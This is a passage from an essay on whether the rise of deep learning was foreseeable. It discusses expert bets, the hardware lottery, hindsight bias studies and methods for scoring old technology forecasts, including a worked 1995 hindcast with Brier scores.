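In the first bet, both men accepted that big networks worked well on large data sets and disagreed only about whether anyone would explain why. Jackel had some reason for optimism, because in 1993 he and other researchers had used learning curves to predict how well a larger network would read digits. But the curves predicted the error without explaining why it fell, and he gave the theorists only five years.

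Vapnik's second bet was more rash than his first. Banks were already reading cheques with neural networks, and companies were using them to detect credit-card fraud. To win, he needed all of these users to switch to something else within ten years. Neither bet mentions faster computers or more data, which Hinton regards as the real obstacles, so two well-placed experts argued about the future of neural networks without treating hardware as the issue.

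Vapnik still objected to neural networks after AlexNet. *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (Lipton, 2015) describes a talk in which Vapnik argued that real knowledge comes from understanding the mathematics and that inventions are trivial by comparison. When people in the audience appealed to biology, he asked, "do you know how the brain works?" Neural networks had been winning contests for years by then, so he can't have been objecting to their performance.

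### What the advocates said at the time

The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983 for *The Wilson Quarterly* and, in the resulting article, described his approach as one that "some tout as the new wave in AI". In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls Hinton speaking enthusiastically of "massive parallelism" and arguing that intelligence would come from vast numbers of simple units working at once. Wright assumed then that people would still have to explain the meanings of words to a machine, whereas language models work out how words relate by predicting text. He doubts that even Hinton had the whole picture in 1983. On this account, Hinton had made a claim about which method would work, but Wright doesn't recall him saying how performance would grow with size, or when.

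Hinton's confidence in particular techniques also changed over time. He says that he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams devised backpropagation in 1981 without knowing of earlier versions, and abandoned it because it didn't work very well on the first thing they tried. He went back to it in 1985 and found that it worked.

Jürgen Schmidhuber was working on deep networks in Munich by 1991. In a thesis that year, his student Sepp Hochreiter analysed how the error signal fades or explodes as it passes back through many layers, and Schmidhuber proposed training a stack of networks one level at a time before giving it the final task. Gwern counts Schmidhuber among the few people who predicted roughly what happened. The 1991 work shows that he thought deep networks were worth fixing, but not that he predicted they would beat other approaches.

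Hinton explained what had gone wrong only much later, saying in the 2012 lecture that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. In a list of his lessons reproduced in University of Waterloo teaching slides, those figures are millions and thousands. The speed figures differ by a factor of a thousand, which is fifteen years of progress at 18 months per doubling. An advocate in 1995 who said that networks needed more computing power could not have said how much.

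### Gwern's epistemic trap

In his draft essay on why deep learning was a surprise, Gwern argues that the doubters were caught in an "epistemic trap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. While compute and data are scarce, researchers get better results by building in their own knowledge of a task, so the most general methods perform worst.
2. Nobody can run a general method at the scale where it would win, so its advantage stays invisible.
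3. Researchers and money go to the methods that look better, and the general method goes on looking useless.
4. Given that record, nobody takes projections of its future seriously, even as the cost of testing it falls.
5. The trap opens only when a test becomes so cheap that people with almost no funding can run many of them.

Gwern concludes that there is "no alternate history" in which neural networks triumph in the 1970s and everything happens decades sooner. He thinks it would have made little difference if somebody had invented backpropagation in the 1950s or convolutional networks in the 1970s. If he is right, the doubters could hardly have known better, even though they were wrong about the outcome.

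The first premise fits the success of support vector machines on small data sets. Minsky and Papert had similarly written in 1969 that fast learning requires a good deal of prior structure. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more generally in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had built in human knowledge, which helped at first but later held them back, while general methods that could use more computation eventually did better.

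Critics thought Sutton had left out much of the human contribution. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that convolutional networks contain built-in knowledge, because their designers assumed that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered that computation works better where data are plentiful, but that a good model of the problem still helps where they are scarce. In the 1990s data were scarce almost everywhere, so even researchers who fully accepted Sutton's lesson might have built knowledge into their systems for the time being.

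Gwern's second premise is too strong. The Bell Labs learning curves had shown how much small experiments can reveal, and researchers had the machines to draw a similar graph for network size. The trap excuses individuals who chose a method that worked better at the time, but it is a weaker excuse for a whole field that hardly tried to draw that graph.

Still, such a graph might not have convinced anyone. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that once researchers have a design that scales, they can train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated abilities will emerge because they help with the training task. In a passage that Liu reprints, he compares two language models, one that guesses "he" or "she" at random and one that always gets it right. The better model's average error is lower by less than 0.02 bits per character. A sceptic could therefore see diminishing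 returns in a nearly flat curve even as the model acquired something that looks like understanding.

In 1992, researchers at IBM measured how well a simple statistical program could predict English text. It guessed each word from the two before it, an idea they called "almost moronic" from a linguist's point of view. They proposed the measurement as a standard test and expected other researchers to improve on their result by using what linguists knew about grammar and meaning. They had chosen nearly the right test, but the programs that later did best on it had no linguistic knowledge put in by hand.

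### The hardware lottery

Gwern's third premise, about money and attention, is partly right. In an interview for the podcast *Machine Learning*, LeCun recalls that when he became interested in neural networks as a student, people in the West had basically stopped working on them, while some in Japan had carried on. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima developed an early convolutional network around 1980. This was one of the key ideas, but it didn't lead to a breakthrough at the time, which suggests that a lack of computing power mattered more than having too few researchers who believed in neural networks.

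*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) blames researchers' equipment, rather than their judgement, for their doubts about neural networks. Hooker defines a hardware lottery as a case where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s were bad at this because every number had to pass through a narrow channel between the memory and the processor. Lisp and Prolog, the popular AI programming languages, suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

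Engineers tried to build special chips for neural networks, but a new chip takes two or three years to develop, and in that time ordinary processors doubling in speed every 18 months became 2.5 to 4 times as fast. Moore's law thus discouraged the development of the hardware that neural networks needed, and no consumer market existed to pay for it until video games created one for graphics chips. Hooker uses two projects to show how much the right hardware mattered. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

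Hooker's history does not fully support her argument. She lists the Ring Array Processor among the machines designed for logic programming, but researchers in Berkeley built it to train neural networks for speech recognition. Some neural network researchers therefore already had suitable hardware in the early 1990s. Hooker also admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The same uncertainty applies to deep learning, which may owe some of its lead over other methods to the accident that graphics chips suit it.

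### Could a supercomputer have settled it earlier?

Moravec, who worked in robotics, described something like Gwern's trap. He estimated that a vision program needs 1 MIPS to follow a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in a jumble. Researchers with 10-MIPS machines could do the last of these only by waiting about an hour for each result. There was no data on more demanding tasks, he wrote, because "research careers are too short". If typical AI programs had only about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, as he held, the long record of failure that doubters could cite was weak evidence of what faster machines would do.

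Much faster machines did exist. According to Moravec, supercomputers did about a billion calculations a second in 1990 and a trillion by 1998. At full speed, the 1990 machine would have taken about 20 years to train AlexNet and the 1998 machine about a week. So by 1998 the calculation itself was possible, 14 years before anyone did it.

Gwern accepts that supercomputers could have produced impressive demonstrations if researchers had known the right techniques. But finding those techniques would have required running many failed prototypes on the same expensive machines. If a $20 million supercomputer lasts three years, seven and a half days of its time costs about $137,000. At that length and price per attempt, a hundred attempts at AlexNet would have taken two years and cost nearly $14 million. With the gaming cards of 2012, a hundred attempts cost about $500. In 1998, researchers would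 have had to ask a funder for millions to test a method that most experts had abandoned, and the photographs to train it on didn't exist yet.

The delay looks less inevitable for smaller networks. In comments under *The Perceptron Controversy*, a history by Yuxi Liu, readers argue about whether the machines of the 1960s and 1970s could have trained the successful networks of the 1990s. One of these networks was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. A commenter puts its training at about 2 × 10¹³ operations and concludes that $10,000 of hardware could have done it in a day in 1970. That price is far too low, because the commenter assumes a dollar for each million operations a second, while the Cray-1 of 1977 cost around $50,000 for the same speed. But the Cray-1 could have done the training in about a day and a half, so with backpropagation a strong demonstration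 was physically possible 15 years earlier.

Another commenter, a computer engineer, objects that such networks would have made no economic sense. A conventional program reuses the same few instructions, while a network has to read all its weights to produce each answer, and memory was expensive. This is a good reason for industry to have ignored neural networks in the 1970s, but a weaker one for a research laboratory that only wanted to know whether they worked.

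By 2000 the cost had fallen a long way. Australian researchers built a cluster of 196 ordinary Pentium III processors for about $151,000 and used it to train a neural network at 163 billion operations a second. At that speed, training the record-breaking digit-recognition network that Cireşan and colleagues produced in 2010 would have taken less than a day. The methods Cireşan's group used were simple, so a group with the same plan could have achieved much the same result ten years earlier.

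The Australian network was itself a large-scale experiment. It had 1.73 million adjustable parameters, nearly 30 times as many as LeCun's network of 1998, and learned to read printed Japanese characters from 9 million examples. It didn't start a boom. Neural networks already led in character recognition, and people who had dismissed their success with digits had little reason to be more impressed by success with Japanese characters.

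## How does knowing the outcome distort judgements of what was foreseeable?

Anyone who now asks whether the doubters should have known better already knows that neural networks succeeded. In the early 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began measuring how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgements of the past. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students.

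### The war with the Gurkhas

In one version, students read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and all but one suffered minor defeats. The passage ended there, and the students assigned a probability to each of four possible outcomes.

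One group of 20 students read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 also read a sentence stating how the war had ended. Each of these four groups read a different ending, so three of the endings were false. All the students had to judge from the passage how probable each outcome had been.

| Outcome | Probability from students told no ending | Probability from students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
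| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students thought the passage had pointed more strongly towards whichever ending they heard. Fischhoff used four episodes in six sub-experiments, which gave 24 comparisons. In every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told roughly doubled the odds they gave it.

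The endings also changed which facts students considered important. Those who heard that the British had won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution from their defeats at 5.8 out of 7, while those who heard that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Readers of old documents about AI are prone to the same bias. Jasper Lupo, who commissioned the 1988 DARPA study, expected neural networks to be the next major advance in computing. This now looks prophetic, but readers can easily overlook the study panels' hopes for gallium arsenide chips and optical devices.

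In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students how each episode had ended but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. Being told an outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who didn't know the endings, had answered. Guessers who had been told an ending put its probability 8.7 points higher than guessers who hadn't. This task is the closest of the three to judging what a researcher in 1995 could have foreseen, and trying to ignore the outcome removed only about a fifth of the effect.

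### Forecasts of Nixon's trips

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or reconstruct them if they had forgotten, and then to say which events had happened.

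After two weeks, 67 per cent of the students recalled giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84 per cent did. For events they believed hadn't happened, only 57 per cent tended to recall figures that were too low, which is hardly more than chance. According to a line fitted to the typical answers, a student who had originally given an event a 30 per cent chance would recall giving it about 65 per cent if it had happened and 26 per cent if it hadn't.

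The students' original forecasts were fairly accurate, but the students reported that one in ten of the events they had called impossible had taken place. The forecasts they remembered making contained almost no such surprises, and Fischhoff and Beyth thought this would make it harder to learn from them. Suppose somebody gives an event a 30 per cent chance, it happens, and he remembers having said 50. He may then prepare better for events he rates at 50 per cent, and be unprepared again when one he rates at 30 happens.

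### How large is the effect?

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. At 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't. Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, and the 2004 analysis found smaller effects for real events and case histories.

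Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other, a 2024 work by Pinto, is probably the same study under another title, because both looked at symptoms of depression and their summaries report the result in almost the same words. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists that replication as a success, with an effect of 0.40.

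So the bias is probably real but moderate, which limits how much it can explain. If hindsight doubles the odds people assign, somebody who now thinks that deep learning deserved a 40 per cent chance in 1995 can correct for this by halving the odds, which gives 25 per cent, still a substantial probability. Results based on a short passage about an unfamiliar war may underestimate the bias in this case, though, because people have been hearing about deep learning's success for more than a decade.

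### Three beliefs about GPT-3

Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three forms of hindsight bias in their review, *Hindsight Bias*. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that nothing else could have happened ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability, in their sense, is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome oneself ("I knew it would happen").

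The reception of GPT-3 provides dated statements for all three. OpenAI released the paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on 28 May 2020. Within days, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) wrote that GPT-3 "is just a bigger GPT-2" and called the paper disappointing. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls this view as the consensus. Half a year later, after people had seen what the model could do, he found researchers "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along".

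This sounds like memory distortion, but Gwern names nobody, so the people who scoffed in May may not be the people who claimed foresight in December. Showing that someone misremembered requires a forecast and a later recollection by the same person. Nostalgebraist left such a forecast in a later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, which predicted that bigger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. He was wrong, but because he wrote it down, he can't easily misremember what he expected. Gwern also admitted in writing in 2020 that he hadn't expected such large gains.

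Gwern also reports the claim of inevitability, that GPT-3 was an obvious result of "just" extrapolating. OpenAI had published its scaling laws a few months earlier, so a reader in May 2020 could have extended the curve to predict the model's prediction error, though not its abilities. But GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as any model behind those curves, and many people expected returns to diminish before models reached that size.

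Roese and Vohs find that a good causal story makes an outcome seem more inevitable. Surprising outcomes can also produce strong hindsight bias, but only once people have found an explanation for them. Gwern gives diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, as an example of a surprise that people hadn't explained. They emerged unexpectedly in 2020 and came to dominate image generation, and two years later he hadn't seen anyone even try to explain why people should have expected it.

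The rise of deep learning makes a very good story, in which computers got faster every year until neural networks worked. A graph of computing power with AlexNet marked at 2012 makes the story even more convincing, though the curve would have looked much the same if AlexNet had failed. Roese and Vohs warn that new ways of visualising data may strengthen hindsight bias for similar reasons. They also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people see many possible causes and outcomes in the future, but reduce the past to one outcome and one or a few causes.

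Whether people believe they saw something coming also depends on their stake in it. According to Roese and Vohs, bystanders tend to say they knew what would happen, while people who feel responsible for a failure tend to say nobody could have known. In 2022 Gwern predicted that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. ChatGPT appeared that November, and those companies hurried to compete with it. Gwern later called his forecast his most important wrong prediction but said he didn't feel bad about it, because such moments "are impossible to predict". He may be right, but people usually say this about their own failed predictions.

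Written forecasts from these years show that AI progress was often a surprise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest held by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, in which professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on two difficult sets of problems. Progress was much faster than they expected. They underestimated it again in a follow-up contest, although GPT-3 and the scaling laws were by then well known.

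People don't necessarily forget that they were uncertain. In *Hindsight bias redefined*, Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) found that participants were well aware of their earlier doubts and were wrong only about timing. Somebody who became convinced about neural networks in 2013 may therefore remember both the doubt and the conviction correctly but misdate the change by several years. This error matters because whether they showed foresight depends on when they changed their mind.

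### Twenty forecasters and one good date

Moravec is the best-known forecaster of machine intelligence who seems to have succeeded. But many people made such forecasts, and writers looking back naturally pick out those who did well.

Suppose 20 people each choose a year at random from the next hundred, and a guess within three years of the truth counts as a success. Each person has a 7 per cent chance. The probability that all 20 miss is 0.93²⁰, or about 23 per cent, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

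1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

or 77 per cent. Somebody who looks back for a prophet will probably find one, even though none of the 20 knew anything.

Real forecasters don't choose at random. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts have tended to say that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. If people in every decade say "in about twenty years", those who say it twenty years before the event will be right, even though their method is no better than that of those who said it earlier. Forecasters also borrow from one another, as Kurzweil and Legg did. If all 20 adopt the same guess, the chance that anyone is right falls back to 7 per cent, but if the guess is right, all 20 will be right and will seem to confirm each other.

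One success is still some evidence of skill. Suppose that one forecaster in 20 is skilled and has a 50 per cent chance of success, while the others have the usual 7 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a successful forecaster is skilled:

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.07) ≈ 0.27

A second success raises this to 73 per cent and a third to 95, provided that the forecasts are about separate questions. Kurzweil repeated 2029 in several books, but that counts as one forecast. A forecaster's reasons also matter, because a date can be right by accident. Kurzweil's date looks good partly because his errors about computing power offset each other.

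The record must also include failed forecasts, and every forecast in it must be specific enough to fail. Gwern's 2022 list is unusually good on the first point, because he left his wrong predictions in place and marked them. But he also predicted "at least one" unexpected development that would make people ask who had ordered it, and later decided that this had been ChatGPT. The same launch therefore appears in his notes as both his worst miss and a success. In a field that moves this fast, a prediction of some unspecified surprise could hardly have failed. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI researchers publicly register their predictions before running an experiment, so that reviewers can tell predictions from explanations thought of afterwards.

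It is just as wrong to dismiss a good forecast because so many others failed. In the example, 18 or 19 of the 20 forecasters miss, but their misses are weak evidence about a forecaster who used a different method, and one success makes that forecaster more than five times as likely to be skilled. Sweeping accounts of past error can leave out such forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, from June 2022, sums up ten years of AI research as "everyone" expecting scaling to break down, which omits Sutskever and the others who bet their careers on its continuing.

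### When the outcome is evidence

An argument that something was foreseeable can be free of hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a test of how well language models detect biased writing in news, applies the label only to texts that present an outcome as having been obvious beforehand. The label does not apply to an article that reports how analysts disagreed and then says that the critics turned out to be right. By that standard, a writer can cite the 1993 Bell Labs learning curves as grounds for optimism about neural networks if they also mention the contrary evidence.

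The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), goes further and argues that it is often rational to raise one's estimate after learning the outcome. He gives two reasons:

- People looking back rarely have all the evidence that was available at the time. Evidence is more often a good guide than a misleading one, so the outcome suggests that the missing part pointed in the right direction. The researchers at Bell Labs, for example, had presumably seen more of their networks' behaviour than they published.
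- Even someone who has all the evidence may be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines a person who has forgotten which of two formulas to use on some medical data. One gives a patient a 99.9 per cent chance of cancer and the other 0.1 per cent. If the patient then gets cancer, the first formula is probably correct. A forecaster in 1995 who couldn't decide between the learning curves and the pessimistic worst-case theory was in a similar position, and AlexNet's success favours the curves.

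Fischhoff and Beyth had already accepted that some updating is reasonable. In their example, someone draws two red balls and two blue ones from an urn, replacing each, and then draws another blue. Before the last draw, the estimated chance of blue was 50 per cent. Afterwards, it is right to think that the chance had been higher. If every mixture of colours was equally likely at the start, the new estimate is 57 per cent.

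*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the argument to memories of one's own forecasts. Let P be the probability that you gave to an event *e*, and suppose you aren't sure what it was. Your best estimate of P should rise when you learn that *e* happened,

E[P | *e*] > E[P]

exactly when you think that P and the truth of *e* are positively correlated, which simply means that you trust your own judgement to some extent. Suppose you said either 20 or 60 per cent, you think each equally likely, and your forecasts are well calibrated, so that events you rate at 60 per cent happen three times as often as events you rate at 20. Your estimate of P begins at 40 per cent. Once the event has happened, the odds are three to one that you said 60, and the estimate rises to 50. That ten-point shift is about the size of the effect Fischhoff measured, and there is nothing irrational about it.

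By the same reasoning, the estimate should fall when an event doesn't happen, in this case from 40 to 33 per cent. The students who recalled their forecasts of Nixon's trips lowered their figures much less consistently than they raised them, which suggests that they were doing something besides rational updating. Hedden also accepts that people may shift too far, or shift to protect their self-esteem. The argument about memory doesn't apply when the earlier estimate is known exactly, as it is for Claude Shannon, who wrote in 1963 that he expected little that was spectacular from neural networks in the next decade or two.

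Hindsight is also useful for future decisions. Roese and Vohs see nothing wrong with using new knowledge to plan, and consider it an error only when applied to people who didn't have it. AlexNet gave a funding agency in 2013 an excellent reason to spend more on neural networks, but it doesn't show that an agency was foolish to spend little in 1995. Learning and bias may come from the same process. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments by Groß and colleagues (2023), who taught people the true values of some quantities they had guessed. The participants then misremembered their old guesses as closer to the truth, but they also made better guesses about new items.

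### Can people correct for it?

Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though getting them to reconstruct how things looked at the time might help. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. Roese and Vohs report that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

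Roese and Vohs recommend a method called "consider the opposite", in which people explain how things could have turned out differently. In one experiment, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. They pooled different remedies, so ineffective ones could have masked one that works, but their result is still a reason not to expect much.

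The method can also backfire. People who have to think of ten ways things could have gone differently find it hard, and take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was bound to happen. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three. For deep learning, one could explain how the 2012 contest might have gone if Fei-Fei Li had listened to the mentor who thought ImageNet was going too far, or if Nvidia had dropped CUDA when its share price collapsed.

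The choice of alternative also matters. If an athlete loses and her coach says she would have won with more training, the coach has imagined a different result but has also neatly explained the defeat, which makes it seem more inevitable. Imagining that researchers in 1998 had a supercomputer has the same drawback, because it encourages the belief that only hardware was holding neural networks back.

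## How can we test whether a development was predictable at the time?

People who know an outcome can't just decide to ignore it, so a test of predictability has to limit how much that knowledge influences the result. One way is to collect old forecasts and score them by rules fixed in advance.

### Scoring old forecasts

Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of this kind, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It collected 769 forecasts, each made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins's team registered its plan beforehand and could check 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for the year 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

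| How the forecasters worked | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extended a measured trend | 80 | 48% |
| Described a trend without measuring it | 37 | 41% |
| Built a model | 109 | 38% |
| Wrote scenarios or played games | 133 | 30% |
| Asked experts | 61 | 16% |

Mullins calculated that random guesses would have succeeded 21 per cent of the time. In her figures, forecasts that extended a hardware trend seem to have done better than polls of researchers, but the difference may reflect the documents she used more than the methods. The results for measured trends come from only three documents, with success rates of 68, 43 and 20 per cent, and nearly all the expert forecasts come from a single RAND study of 1964. The RAND experts also predicted some things that already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

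The scoring rule can also produce odd results. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1975 forecast that correctly described the antennas at three tracking stations in 1985. Mullins's team marked it wrong because the antennas had been there since 1972. In 1988, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer with the brain's computing power before 2010, which was 22 years away. The rule allows 6.6 years either side, so his forecast would count as a failure because Virginia Tech's 2003 machine, at half the price, came slightly too early. His forecast of a $1,000 computer for 2030 would count as a success because its window of 12.6 years either side includes 2020.

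Mullins's test can't support her conclusion that every method beats guessing. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and checked whether the data ruled that out. The experts did worse than her figure for guessing, but there were too few data to rule out that they were at least as good, and she took this as a sign that they had done better than guessing.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) also doubts the 21 per cent figure. Forecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments chose among fixed answers, so we can calculate how often random guessing would be right. We can seldom do this for old forecasts, which also seldom come with probabilities. Without probabilities, it is hard to judge a forecaster who was right half the time, because that result is excellent if they claimed 50 per cent confidence but poor if they claimed 90.

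### Why do the hit rates differ so much?

Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of forecasters who weren't famous for having been right. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, made in their nonfiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and offered readers $5 for each error they found in its scoring.

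Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that, among predictions looking at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got 44 per cent right, Clarke 47 and Heinlein 32. On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

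The software engineer Dan Luu is a much harsher grader. He chose futurists from a list on Wikipedia and scored the accuracy of their predictions at 7 per cent for Ray Kurzweil, 3 per cent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for the business writer Patrick Dixon. Kurzweil's admirers had claimed 86 per cent accuracy for the same set of his predictions.

Luu and Arb scored different people and treated doubtful cases differently. Arb's percentages leave out predictions that were ambiguous or nearly right. If all of these counted as wrong, Asimov would fall to 35 per cent, Clarke to 40 and Heinlein to 28. Luu objects that a nearly right prediction is still wrong. He also refuses to score statements that something "may well" happen, which Arb sometimes counted as correct.

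Doubtful cases can outnumber clear ones in scoring old predictions. In a 2020 exercise, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Luu averaged the ratings, which put 3 predictions at true, 32 at false and the other 70 in between. Kurzweil's record therefore depends mostly on how the scorer counts those 70.

Two scorings of the same book can differ. Muehlhauser (2017) calls *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, one of the "most famous and respected products ...". Karnofsky cites a 2002 paper that judged about 45 per cent of the book's forecasts accurate, while Mullins's team checked 32 forecasts and judged 12 of them, or 38 per cent, accurate.

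Luu's and Mullins's findings about trends also seem to contradict each other, because they studied different kinds of forecast. In Mullins's study, forecasts based on measured trends did best, but they predicted only the quantity being measured. Luu found that futurists who applied one big idea to everything, such as Moore's law, did badly, but they were using trends to predict how people would live. Dixon, for example, was roughly right about the falling cost of telephone lines and concluded that homes would have many of them. Moravec's forecast of computing speed is the kind Mullins studied, while his forecast of humanlike robots is the kind Luu studied, so no single hit rate applies to both.

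Scores like these say how often forecasts of a certain type come true. They don't say whether the evidence supported a particular forecast.

### A hindcast from 1995

To test the evidence itself, one can run a hindcast, as Farmer and Lafond did for the costs of technologies. For AI in 1995, the procedure might go as follows:

1. Choose a date, such as 31 December 1995, and use only figures that someone had published by then.
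2. List trends and rival methods by a rule that ignores how they turned out. It could include every technology with ten years of data, or every approach that had its own session at a 1995 conference.
3. Decide how to extend each trend, when to check it and what counts as a hit. Write down a probability for each.
4. Look up the outcomes and score the probabilities.

The table applies this to five trends in computing. The projection for computing per dollar uses the standard doubling time of 18 months, and the others extrapolate from at least ten years of past growth. The forecaster gives each projection a two-in-three chance of a hit. For the first four, a hit means that the actual value falls within a factor of six of the projection, the range that Farmer and Lafond's method gives for transistors over 17 years.

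| Trend in 1995 | Checked in | Projection | Outcome | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 2012 | 2,600-fold gain | 3,000- to 8,600-fold | Yes |
| Disk storage | 2012 | 86-fold gain | about 1,600-fold | No |
| Intel's fastest clock speed | 2012 | 15 gigahertz | about 4 gigahertz | Yes |
| Monthly price of a one-megabit line | 2001 | $4,100 | $400 | No |
| Chess rating passes the world champion's | 1997 | 1997 | 1997 | Yes |

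*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. They extended the line and correctly predicted the year a program would overtake Garry Kasparov.

A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Lower is better. At two in three, each hit scores 0.11 and each miss 0.44, for an average of 0.24 over the five trends. Somebody who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, and somebody who said 95 per cent would score 0.36. Trends in computing were informative in 1995, but on this small sample they didn't justify anything like certainty.

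The clock-speed row shows why the details have to be settled first. Intel's fastest processor ran at 16 megahertz in 1985, 33 in 1990 and 200 in 1995. Extrapolating from all ten years gives the 15 gigahertz in the table, but extrapolating from only the last five gives about 90, a clear miss. The date of the check also matters. For 2020, the ten-year trend projects 110 gigahertz, but real processors ran at about 5. Someone who already knows the answer can easily find a window and a date that make the forecast look good.

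Forecasts about rival methods are harder to score because there are so few outcomes. One of the two imaginary forecasters of 1995 gave neural networks a 20 per cent chance of beating other methods at recognising photographs, and the other gave them a 95 per cent chance. Suppose they apply those figures to each yearly ImageNet contest. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and neural networks won from 2012 until the contest ended in 2017. The table gives each forecaster's average Brier score up to three different dates.

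| Contests counted | Said 20% | Said 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 2010–2012 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 2010–2017 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The cautious forecaster is ahead after AlexNet's victory but behind five years later. However, the later contests are hardly separate tests, because by then everyone had copied the winner, so the choice of method effectively happened only once.

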